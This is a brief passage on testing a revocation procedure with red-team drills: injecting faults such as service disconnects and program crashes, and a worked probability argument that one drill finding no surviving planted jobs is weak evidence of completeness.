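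Later drills should include faults. The first team can disconnect one service halfway through and see whether the second team reports that service's status as unknown. The first team can also crash the revocation program between two steps. After restarting, the program should continue with the same cut and keep the fences already in place.

A single drill that finds no surviving jobs is weak evidence that the revocation procedure is complete. If the procedure misses one job in 20, independently, a drill with 12 planted jobs will still find no survivors 54% of the time. Five such drills would all find none only about 5% of the time. The misses may not be independent, since a team that forgets to search one region will miss every job there, so each drill should put its jobs in different places.
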